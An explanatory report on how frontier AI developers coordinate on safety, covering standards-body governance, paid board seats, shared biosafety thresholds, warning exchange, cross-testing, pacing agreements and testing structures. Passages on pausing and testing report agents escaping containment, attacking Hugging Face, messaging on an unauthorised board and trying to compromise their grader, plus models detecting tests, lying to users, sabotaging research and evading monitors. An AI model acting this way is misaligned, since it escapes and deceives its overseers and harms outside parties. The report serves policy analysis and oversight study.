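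- due process, with published procedures and fair consideration of objections;
- a way to appeal.

An objector typically receives a written answer and can appeal if the committee did not follow its procedures. At the International Organization for Standardization, a draft standard needs support from two thirds of the national bodies that actively participate, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. If 30 active members vote, with 21 in favour and nine against, the draft meets the first requirement with 70% support but fails the second because 30% of the votes are against it.

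The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers in the United States, normally allows no single category of interest, such as producers or users, more than a third of the seats on a committee that votes on safety standards. A board made up entirely of AI developers would exceed that limit. The Frontier Model Forum does not claim to be an accredited standards developer, but SAFA would have to consider the limit if it wanted its standards to carry similar weight. Balancing the committee and providing written answers also take time. An international standard often takes about three years to write, and AI developers replace their models several times in that period.

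Open meetings create a different problem, because a company can fill them with its own supporters. This happened at the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes a model code for electrical wiring that many American states and cities adopt as law. The code approved steel conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside walls. In 1980 the association was due to vote on whether to also approve plastic conduit, made by a company called Indian Head.

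Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting. Together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied alone recruited 155, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. Organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits explained their opposition at the meeting, and the proposal lost 394 to 390.

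Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had got round its rules without breaking them. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in lost profits, which the law triples. Allied argued that it was protected because governments adopted the code, and antitrust law generally allows companies to lobby governments.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court rejected this defence seven to two. The association was a private body that included competitors with a financial interest in the result, and the damages came from the code's own effect on the market, not from any law that adopted it. Companies could still help write standards and argue for their position on its technical merits, but they could not bias the process by filling it with voters who shared their interest in keeping out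 a competitor.

One vote per company would have stopped most of those recruits from voting. A waiting period also helps, and the fire association now requires at least 180 days of membership to vote at its technical meetings. Neither rule would stop a few large companies that already hold most of the seats from controlling the vote, which is the more likely problem in a small AI body.

### Paid seats at the Agentic AI Foundation

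Some bodies sell seats openly. The Agentic AI Foundation, which develops shared protocols for AI agents, belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source software projects. It publishes what each level of membership costs and provides:

| Level | Fee for Linux Foundation members | Role in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
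| Gold | $200,000 | The right to nominate a candidate for one shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000–75,000, depending on number of employees | A place in working groups and the right to nominate people to committees |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | None | Participation without votes or board seats |

Companies that do not yet belong to the Linux Foundation pay up to $20,000 more. The foundation's charter takes precedence over this list of benefits, which the foundation can change. In April 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation also promised Platinum members "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions" on its *Members* page.

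The eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation had 190 members in May 2026 (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026), so the Platinum members, who are entitled to eight of the nine board seats, make up about 4% of the membership. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) lists 18 companies that had recently joined at the Gold level. At $200,000 each, those 18 would together pay $3.6 million for a share in one seat, while the Platinum members pay $2.8 million for eight.

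A July 2026 copy of the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page lists representatives from seven of the eight Platinum members, all except Block. It also lists Zhong Wu of Shopify, who represents the Gold members. All eight Platinum firms have a seat on the Technical Committee, which an Anthropic employee chairs.

Under the Agentic AI Foundation's *project proposals* rules, a new project needs votes from more than half of all the committee's members, and then the board's approval, to be accepted. Five of the eight members must therefore vote in favour, however many attend, so being absent has the same effect as voting no.

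Members at lower levels have more influence over drafting proposals. The board set up seven working groups, open to members at every level, to draft proposals on subjects such as security and agent identity. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* page, employees of Cisco and Shopify chair two of them. But the Platinum firms have nearly all the votes when those proposals reach the board.

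This arrangement has advantages for technical protocols, because the companies that will build the products have an incentive to make the protocols work, and anyone who dislikes the result can write a different one. Nalley, who chairs the Governing Board, credits the foundation's neutral governance with helping OpenAI and Anthropic develop a joint standard for interactive displays inside chatbots. His position gives him an interest in that account, but both companies use the standard in their products.

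Paid seats are harder to defend in a body that judges whether competitors' products are safe. The eight largest payers could set a test that suited their own models, and the universities and public agencies best placed to object would have no vote. Smaller payers also cannot buy a seat later, because the Platinum places are all taken.

### The dispute over a "cartel"

Aidan Gomez made his "cartel" accusation in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which he published on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He objected to a plan for the same few companies to set safety standards for the whole world and decide how fast the technology advances. In his view, they were using fear to get an exemption from competition law.

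Gomez compared the plan to US regulation of credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission decided that certain rules for financial firms would rely on ratings from three approved agencies, but it did not publish criteria for approving others. The agencies charged the companies whose bonds they rated. In 2000 there were still only three approved agencies, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

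The comparison is partly right. A body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paid to test their own models would have the same conflict of interest as the rating agencies, and SAFA has no settled membership criteria. But the Commission approved several more agencies in the 1980s and early 1990s, before mergers reduced the number to three again. The Commission's rules also gave financial firms a legal reason to use approved ratings, whereas no law yet gives anyone a reason to use SAFA's standards.

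Gomez wants governments to lead instead. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he expects solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, and thinks countries must coordinate them globally. He also praised President Trump's opposition to self-regulation. Cohere sells AI to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries, so it has a commercial interest in keeping larger rivals from writing the rules.

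Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) made a similar criticism, describing Amodei's plan as raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts an expensive rule because it will hurt competitors more. It noted that Anthropic would gain this advantage only if the state imposed the same duties on the others. A voluntary standard costs Cohere nothing by itself, but it could become expensive if governments or large customers began to require it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* shared Ferguson's concern that expensive rules would favour large companies. Databricks co-founder Konwinski (2026) had also warned in July, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, against letting a few private companies decide who may work at the frontier and what research they may do.

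Some people in the industry feared that developers of open models would have little part in writing standards that might later apply to them. According to Li Jia, SAFA's planners did not expect to assess most of these developers at first, but their models could come under its standards once the models became capable enough. Some standards could be especially hard for these developers to meet because they publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and modify them. For example, a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be demanding for OpenAI, but impossible for a company whose model thousands of people have already copied.

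The leading developers' main reply is that the public expects them to cooperate. CNA reported that Sam Altman told a conference in San Francisco on 15 September that it was "great for our industry to say we want to come together" and make sure there was enough time to develop AI safely. He said people became very frightened at any suggestion that some companies might not do the right thing. Amodei has also argued that regulation covering every US frontier developer would be the most effective way to slow down, because it would bind those unwilling to cooperate. He thereby answers the charge that he wants a private club, but critics can still argue that regulation would suit Anthropic.

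According to unnamed sources in Li Jia's account, the three companies first sought a joint framework with the government, but the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before it did more. This makes a deliberate plot to exclude rivals less likely, but the exclusion could still do harm, since three firms with good intentions can write standards around the way their own products work.

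### Seats, observers and published thresholds

One remedy is to reserve seats for people who represent the public. The Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance, another Linux Foundation project, does something similar for researchers. Its *TAC Charter* gives the highest-paying members up to seven seats on the technical committee and reserves one for an academic or research nominee. However, the committee itself chooses among the nominees, and the paying members' representatives can outvote the person it picks.

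The number of public seats has to fit the quota, the number of votes needed to pass a proposal. If three public members joined a board of six developers, the developers could pass anything they agreed on under a simple majority (five votes) or a two-thirds majority (six). They would need a public member's support only if the quota were seven, but then any three developers could block a proposal. Counting the two groups separately would be better, with approval requiring four of the six developers and two of the three public members. The developers could not then act alone, and no single firm could block the rest. FINRA goes further and gives public members more seats on its board than the industry has.

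How independent public members are depends on who chooses them. SAFA's planners were discussing several people from outside the companies as possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The planners had not yet approached some of them. A well-known chair could make the body more credible, but the three founding companies would still have the final say if they could remove the chair.

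Observers can attend meetings without voting. The Agentic AI Foundation records its Technical Committee's meetings and lets anyone watch, so a company without a seat can learn early what the committee is planning and object in public. A safety body could also open its meetings on test methods or reporting rules, but not those where members share details of a jailbreak that still works. It could admit a few observers to those closed meetings if they signed confidentiality agreements, but they could then tell other firms without seats very little.

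Admitting developers by a published capability threshold would most directly address Gomez's complaint about the rating agencies. Any developer whose model passed the threshold could join and vote, and existing members could not refuse it. This would also fit Ostrom's observation that lasting arrangements usually let people affected by the rules help change them. The Forum's 12-month definition could serve as a starting point, but someone would still have to choose the tests, and a model may be ahead in programming and behind in biology. As aicentral notes, a firm that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can clear it. The same is true of a membership threshold, so an independent panel would be a better choice to set it than the existing members.

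The rating agencies also show the limits of open entry. In 2006, Congress created a formal procedure for new agencies to qualify. About ten agencies now have approval, but the same three still issue more than 90% of ratings. A published threshold would similarly give a new AI developer a vote, but not the staff to join every working group or the computers to check tests that larger members propose.

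## Agreeing on thresholds, incident reports and the pace of development

Competing developers have so far agreed on part of a danger threshold and on a channel for exchanging warnings. Two of them have also tested each other's models. Competing developers have discussed slowing development together but have not agreed to do it.

### A shared threshold for biological weapons

In a developer's safety policy, a threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the developer promises extra tests or safeguards. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* described the biological threshold that its six members had come closest to agreeing on. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, beyond what they could do with other resources.

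The members had already written their own thresholds. The Forum compared them, consulted experts from companies, universities and governments, and published what the thresholds had in common. No member had to give up its own version, and the wording still differed:

| Developer | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |
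| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical education | Obtain, produce or deploy a weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Become much more able to cause mass casualties | Not stated |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Consistently carry out complex laboratory work | Resources currently available |
| Microsoft ("high" level) | Someone with moderate skills | Develop and deliver a known threat | Not stated |
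| OpenAI ("high" level) | A novice with basic technical training | Create a known threat | Tools of 2021 |

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose novices can correctly plan 10% of the steps in a test with the tools of 2021, 18% with the online resources of 2023, 30% with everything available today and 36% with a new model. The new model adds 26 percentage points over OpenAI's 2021 baseline, 18 over Anthropic's 2023 baseline and 6 over Amazon's present-day baseline. If all three companies regarded 15 points as significant, the same model would cross OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds but not Amazon's.

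A baseline of current resources also rises with every release, including a rival's, so a long series of small improvements might never count as significant, however large their combined effect. The Forum recognised this problem but thought a baseline fixed to a particular year might become too rigid as other risks changed, and it left the question open.

It also left each developer to decide what "significant" means. No single test can show whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the Forum recommended combining several kinds of evidence, but it could not say which combination would be enough. Two developers with the same threshold and equally capable models could therefore reach different conclusions in good faith, and a developer with a release date to meet would have a reason to prefer the more lenient conclusion.

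The Forum advises developers to use the threshold mainly to decide on further assessments or safeguards, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, which a model cannot supply. Crossing the threshold does not oblige a developer to stop. Members fully agreed only on a threshold for models that help attackers with little skill. Several members also have thresholds for models that help trained biologists make new and more dangerous weapons, but the Forum found no consensus on those.

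### Exchanging warnings

The Forum's members also exchange warnings under the agreement they signed in March 2025, which covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. For threats, members can share who may be trying to break into a model and how. Capabilities of concern include dangerous autonomy and help with weapons or cyberattacks.

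The Forum describes the voluntary agreement as enabling members to share information rather than requiring them to. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, a company that learns of a jailbreak can try it on its own model and train the model to resist it. Using the details to build a more capable product would break the agreement, although other members might find that hard to prove.

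In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the material to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could help with either legitimate research or an attack.

But the Forum did not say how many warnings members had exchanged, or give an example of a flaw that one company had fixed because another reported it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether one company supplies most of the warnings. In May 2026 the exchange was still limited to the six members, though the Forum planned to try it with other frontier developers.

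According to the Forum's May brief, companies may withhold information about problems because they fear being punished by a regulator, giving a rival an advantage or being sued. They would share less if telling other members about a problem could also trigger a legal duty to report it to the government. Sharing too much is also a problem, since warnings without context can make urgent ones harder to notice.

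The same brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum's agreement covers only sharing, and its categories suit attacks and misuse better than accidents, which have no category of their own. Members could classify a model that escaped its test environment as a flaw or as a sign of dangerous autonomy.

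### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests of their own choosing on the other's released models, and both published their results in August. According to their reports, each company gave the other access through an API, the connection that customers' software uses to reach a model, and turned off some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

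Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and trying to avoid being shut down. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more readily helped simulated users with harmful requests, including some about biological weapons. All the models from both companies except o3 flattered users to some degree.

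OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

Anthropic rated a rival's models as highly as its own, which suggests that competitors can test one another fairly. But the results dated quickly. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, and the tests covered neither model. The arrangement also depended on the companies keeping access to each other's models. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude, alleging a breach of its terms, though it said it would still allow safety tests.

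The two companies later discussed a formal version, which The Information first reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), a Taiwanese news site that summarised the report, says that the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier that year. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

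It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic ever completed the deal. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, and Fladgate both described the negotiations as ongoing, but the original report placed them earlier in the year. Leaving out unreleased models would have made the deal easier to sign but less useful, because testers could find faults only after customers had started using a model.

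### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. The second was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

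In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environment during a test of hacking skills, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over computers across the entire internet.

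He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take enough time to make models safe, not to stop training them.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, developers would admit embedded assessors, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Only the second step depends on rival companies acting together, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it would need government support because of competition law.

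In the second step, according to Holland & Knight, companies could agree to set checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass shared safety tests before its developer went further. They could also agree to limit the computing power used in training, how they structure training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, the step that does not require rivals to act together. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For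 AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Musk's version focused on testing before release, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, in which most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. Hassabis also publicly endorsed Amodei's call, and his own July proposal for a standards body focused on testing before release too.

Zuckerberg saw no need for a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed warnings about human extinction as unscientific and opposed new regulation, according to Fladgate. But he said that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should shut down rather than ship unsafe products. Huang's standard is severe, but each company could apply it alone. Developers train their models on Nvidia's chips, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

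Some staff at AI companies raised the issue before their chief executives did. In a July 2026 letter, they asked for government support for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which quotes the letter, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a stated level of capability is developed in a given country or worldwide. The definition does not include a way to measure that level.

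### What a pacing agreement has to specify

An agreement to "slow down" would mean something different to each company that signed it. A usable one has to say what it limits, when the limit starts, how members check compliance, when the limit ends and what happens if someone breaks it. A simple version might read:

- Quantity limited: no member starts a training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power.
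- Trigger: the limit starts when any member's model succeeds in more than half of its attempts at an agreed hacking test.
- Check: an outside assessor inspects every member's computing records each month.
- Release condition: a member may resume once its models pass an agreed containment test.
- Response to a breach: the assessor investigates within ten days and, if it confirms the breach, the other members may resume too.

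Computing power is the easiest quantity to count. It also depends on a specialised supply chain, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that this gives anyone trying to restrain AI considerable leverage. But better methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing power, so a limit on it would gradually weaken. Limiting capability would address the danger more directly, but the researcher Nathan Lambert argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

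How fast AI improves itself is even harder to observe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering customers' questions. Rivals can easily see each other's product releases, but a limit on releases would not restrict the most advanced work inside the companies.

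An equal limit on every company also tends to preserve their current ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A company that is behind might reasonably ask for a limit that the leader would reach first.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and that any developer that finds one pause the relevant work. The other developers then pause related work too, and they all resume only when they have met certain safety thresholds. Under this scheme, a leading developer would have reason to test lightly, since a worrying result would stop its own progress, while one that had fallen behind could gain time by raising an alarm over weak evidence. Giving every developer the same tests and the same outside tester would reduce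 both temptations.

Members also have to decide whether to resume development separately or together after a pause. Letting each company resume once its own models pass rewards those that do their safety work quickly, but also those that learn to pass the test without making their models safer. If they all wait until every member's models pass, the slowest company can hold up the rest. A fixed end date avoids that, but the pause may end before anyone has solved the problem that caused it.

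### When nobody can see whether one company has stopped

Rivals might try to replace most of these terms with a single promise to hold back if the others do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic made such a pledge to slow down earlier in 2026, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". OpenAI has a rule that works in the opposite direction. Since 2025, its safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

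The promise is hard to apply when one company can't be inspected. Suppose developers A, B and C agree not to start large training runs for six months. A and B let outsiders inspect their computing records, but C does not, so the others must judge it by its chip orders, electricity use and staff movements. In any month, C has a 10% chance of looking suspicious if it is honest and 50% if it is cheating.

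A and B have to decide how many suspicious months they will tolerate before they conclude that C has not held.

| A and B resume after | Chance that they resume although C is honest | Chance that C cheats for six months without a response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 suspicious month | 47% | 2% |
| 2 suspicious months | 11% | 11% |
| 3 suspicious months | 2% | 34% |

If they respond to the first sign, an honest C has almost a 50% chance of ending the pause by accident. If they wait for a third sign, a dishonest C has about a one-in-three chance of training for the whole period without a response, and it gets a head start of at least three months even if they do respond.

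A mistaken suspicion can also end the whole pause, even though no company meant to break its promise. If A wrongly suspects C and resumes, B can see that A has resumed and may do the same, and then so may C. Adding members creates more pairs of companies in which one might suspect the other.

Inspecting C would help far more than changing the number of suspicious months that triggers a response. Suppose an assessor inside C wrongly reports a breach in 1% of months and detects a real one in 95%. Even if A and B respond to the first report, there is only a 6% chance that a false report ends the pause when C is honest, and a dishonest C will almost certainly be caught within two months. If C refuses to admit an assessor, the others could restrict the agreement to activity they can see from outside, such as releases. They could also require an inquiry before anyone resumes, so that a single misleading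 sign would not end the agreement.

Inspection does not solve the problem if C would rather race regardless of what the others do. The New Indian Express describes a two-player model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that separates these cases. "Trust" is an assurance game, so better information could help the players cooperate. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard uses the time to catch up. An assessor would reveal that C was still training, but according to the model, C would stop only if it came to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought.

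### The pauses of 2026

Several companies held back models or training in 2026, but each decided alone. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result, as Tech Trenches reports. Meta also delayed its Muse agent.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and halted work on its next model, Astra. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI suspended its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The outside testers then found that Astra could detect that it was being tested about half the time. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. A release condition agreed among developers could have required a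 clearer test result first.

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update that had proved good at lying to users during testing. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Fladgate. OpenAI set that bar itself, and its decision did not require any rival to hold back a comparable model.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, moving the start of pretraining for its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and compliance work and was transferring more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with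 its security by January.

The company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Anthropic itself decides which projects qualify, and a project that makes a model more reliable could also make it more capable.

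Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify either measure, because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date and the company itself decides when the work is good enough to proceed. It does believe that Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released two new models on 9 November.

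No joint pause appears to have taken place by early December 2026. The companies came closest to joint action in their work on common standards. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported OpenAI's September statement that it, Google and Anthropic had been cooperating for several weeks. A few hours after Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but UA.News does not report that OpenAI matched the delay.

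Amodei no longer relies on rivals to agree. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral and asks for legislation that would apply to the other developers. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first. But he also wrote, as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution".

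## Central control or separate decisions by each firm

Developers that agree on what to test for still have to decide whether to give the testing to one central body or each arrange their own. A central body saves them from paying for the same work several times, but any mistake it makes affects every developer.

### Three ways to test for one capability

Suppose three developers each have a new model and want to know whether it can break into a company's network without human help. They could organise the testing in three ways:

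- Central testing: one body tests all three models with the same method.
- Separate testing: each developer chooses its own tester, which reports only to that developer.
- Shared testing: each developer chooses its own tester, but the testers pass their findings to all three developers.

| | Central testing | Separate testing | Shared testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated cost | Low | High | High, plus the cost of exchanging findings |
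| Knowledge of each developer's systems | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Speed | Slow when several models arrive together | Fast | Fast, apart from checking others' warnings |
| Comparability of results | High | Low | Moderate, if some tests are the same |
| Leakage of secrets | One body holds everyone's | Each tester holds one developer's | Some findings reach rivals |
| Exposure to one shared mistake | High | Low, but each developer depends on its own tester | Low, if the testers' methods differ |

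If a test costs 3 to build and 1 to run on each model, testing three models centrally costs 6 in total. If three testers each build their own test and run it on one model, the total is 12. The three could save money by using a common test, but its weaknesses would then affect all their results.

No body yet tests every frontier developer's models. SAFA might test some developers' models, though this would overlap with government testing. The closest equivalent so far is an early 2026 exercise in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that such agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they operate without permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. METR could reach one conclusion about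 all four rivals because it had put them through the same process.

Separate testing makes it harder to compare the dangers of different developers' models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists two models from 5 February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, but declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Although Apollo had worked on both models, readers could not learn from it which was more dangerous.

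A central tester would also be an attractive target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's computer systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A body that held three developers' unreleased models would have much more to lose.

### How often testers miss a hazard

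Suppose all three models have the same hidden hazard. A well-funded central tester misses it 10% of the time, while three smaller testers each miss it 20% of the time.

Central testing therefore leaves a 10% chance that no developer learns of the hazard. Under separate testing, each developer's own tester has a 20% chance of missing it. If the testers' errors are independent, all three miss the hazard only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but at least one misses it 49% of the time. The 49% matters more for a hazard such as help with biological weapons, where one unsafe model is enough to cause a disaster.

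Under shared testing, a discovery by any tester protects all three developers, so they miss the hazard only when every tester misses it, which happens 0.8% of the time. This assumes that every warning reaches the other developers and convinces them. If only half of the warnings did, a developer would miss the hazard 7.2% of the time (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6), still less often than with the central tester.

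The advantage shrinks quickly if the testers use the same methods. In the table below, each tester misses the hazard 20% of the time. Some of those misses come from a weakness in a shared method, which makes all three testers miss the hazard together, and the rest are independent.

| Share of each tester's misses that comes from the common method | Chance that all three miss the hazard |
|---|---|
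| None | 0.8% |
| A quarter | 5.4% |
| Half | 10.1% |
| Three quarters | 15.0% |
| All | 20.0% |

Once about half of the misses have a common cause, three testers do no better than the central one and cost twice as much. Hiring more testers barely helps, because six with the same weakness would still all miss the hazard 10.0% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% if their errors were independent.

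AI testers seem to share some weaknesses. Developers choose them separately but often choose the same ones. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI names METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers, and METR and Apollo have also worked with Anthropic. Testers also increasingly rely on AI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. If several testers use the same model to read transcripts, they could all miss the same thing.

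A model's behavior can also mislead every tester in the same way. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo and OpenAI have found that models may behave differently when they detect a test. A tester can reduce this problem by watching a model during ordinary work inside the company, but only if the company gives the tester access.

Shared testing also produces more false alarms. If three testers each wrongly flag about 5% of harmless models, a harmless model has a 14% chance of being flagged by at least one of them. Developers would need a way to check one another's warnings, or they would learn to ignore them.

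### Dispersed knowledge

In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerned particular times and places, such as which machine was idle or which ship had room for more cargo. Hayek concluded that the people who had this knowledge should make the decisions, and that they could learn from prices what they needed to know about everyone else. If tin became scarce, its price would rise and users would buy less of it, even if they never found out why it was scarce.

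The part about local knowledge fits AI developers well. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and later a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI for three weeks. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. A central body that tested only the finished models would probably have missed these vulnerabilities, because they were in each company's internal systems.

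Hayek's explanation of how prices coordinate separate decisions does not carry over to safety. No price rises when OpenAI finds a flaw, so Anthropic will hear about it only if someone tells it. Some of the relevant knowledge also applies to more than one company, since four rivals had the same kind of containment failure in 2026. Hayek's argument therefore supports testing inside each company, but it gives no reason to keep the results private.

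### When a uniform rule does better

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates argued that letting each area choose its own level of a service is at least as good as giving every area the same level, if a central government couldn't provide the service for less and the service affects nobody outside the area that receives it. Effects on people outside the area, called spillovers, can reverse this result because a local government ignores them.

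Suppose developers A, B and C would choose to test their models for 2, 4 and 6 weeks because those lengths are best for their own businesses. Testing for too long or too short causes a loss equal to the square of the error in weeks, so a 2-week error is four times as bad as a 1-week error. If each developer's testing affects only itself, these choices cause no loss. But if testing also protects rivals and the public, the best lengths might each be 2 weeks longer, at 4, 6 and 8 weeks.

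| Rule | Weeks of testing (A, B, C) | Total loss without spillovers | Total loss with spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer chooses | 2, 4, 6 | 0 | 12 |
| All test for 6 weeks | 6, 6, 6 | 20 | 8 |
| All test for at least 5 weeks | 5, 5, 6 | 10 | 6 |

With spillovers, a uniform 6 weeks of testing is better than separate choices, and a minimum of 5 weeks is better still because C can test for longer. A central body that knew enough could avoid any loss by setting a different length for each developer, an option Oates's comparison leaves out. But it would need information from developers that have an incentive to ask for less testing.

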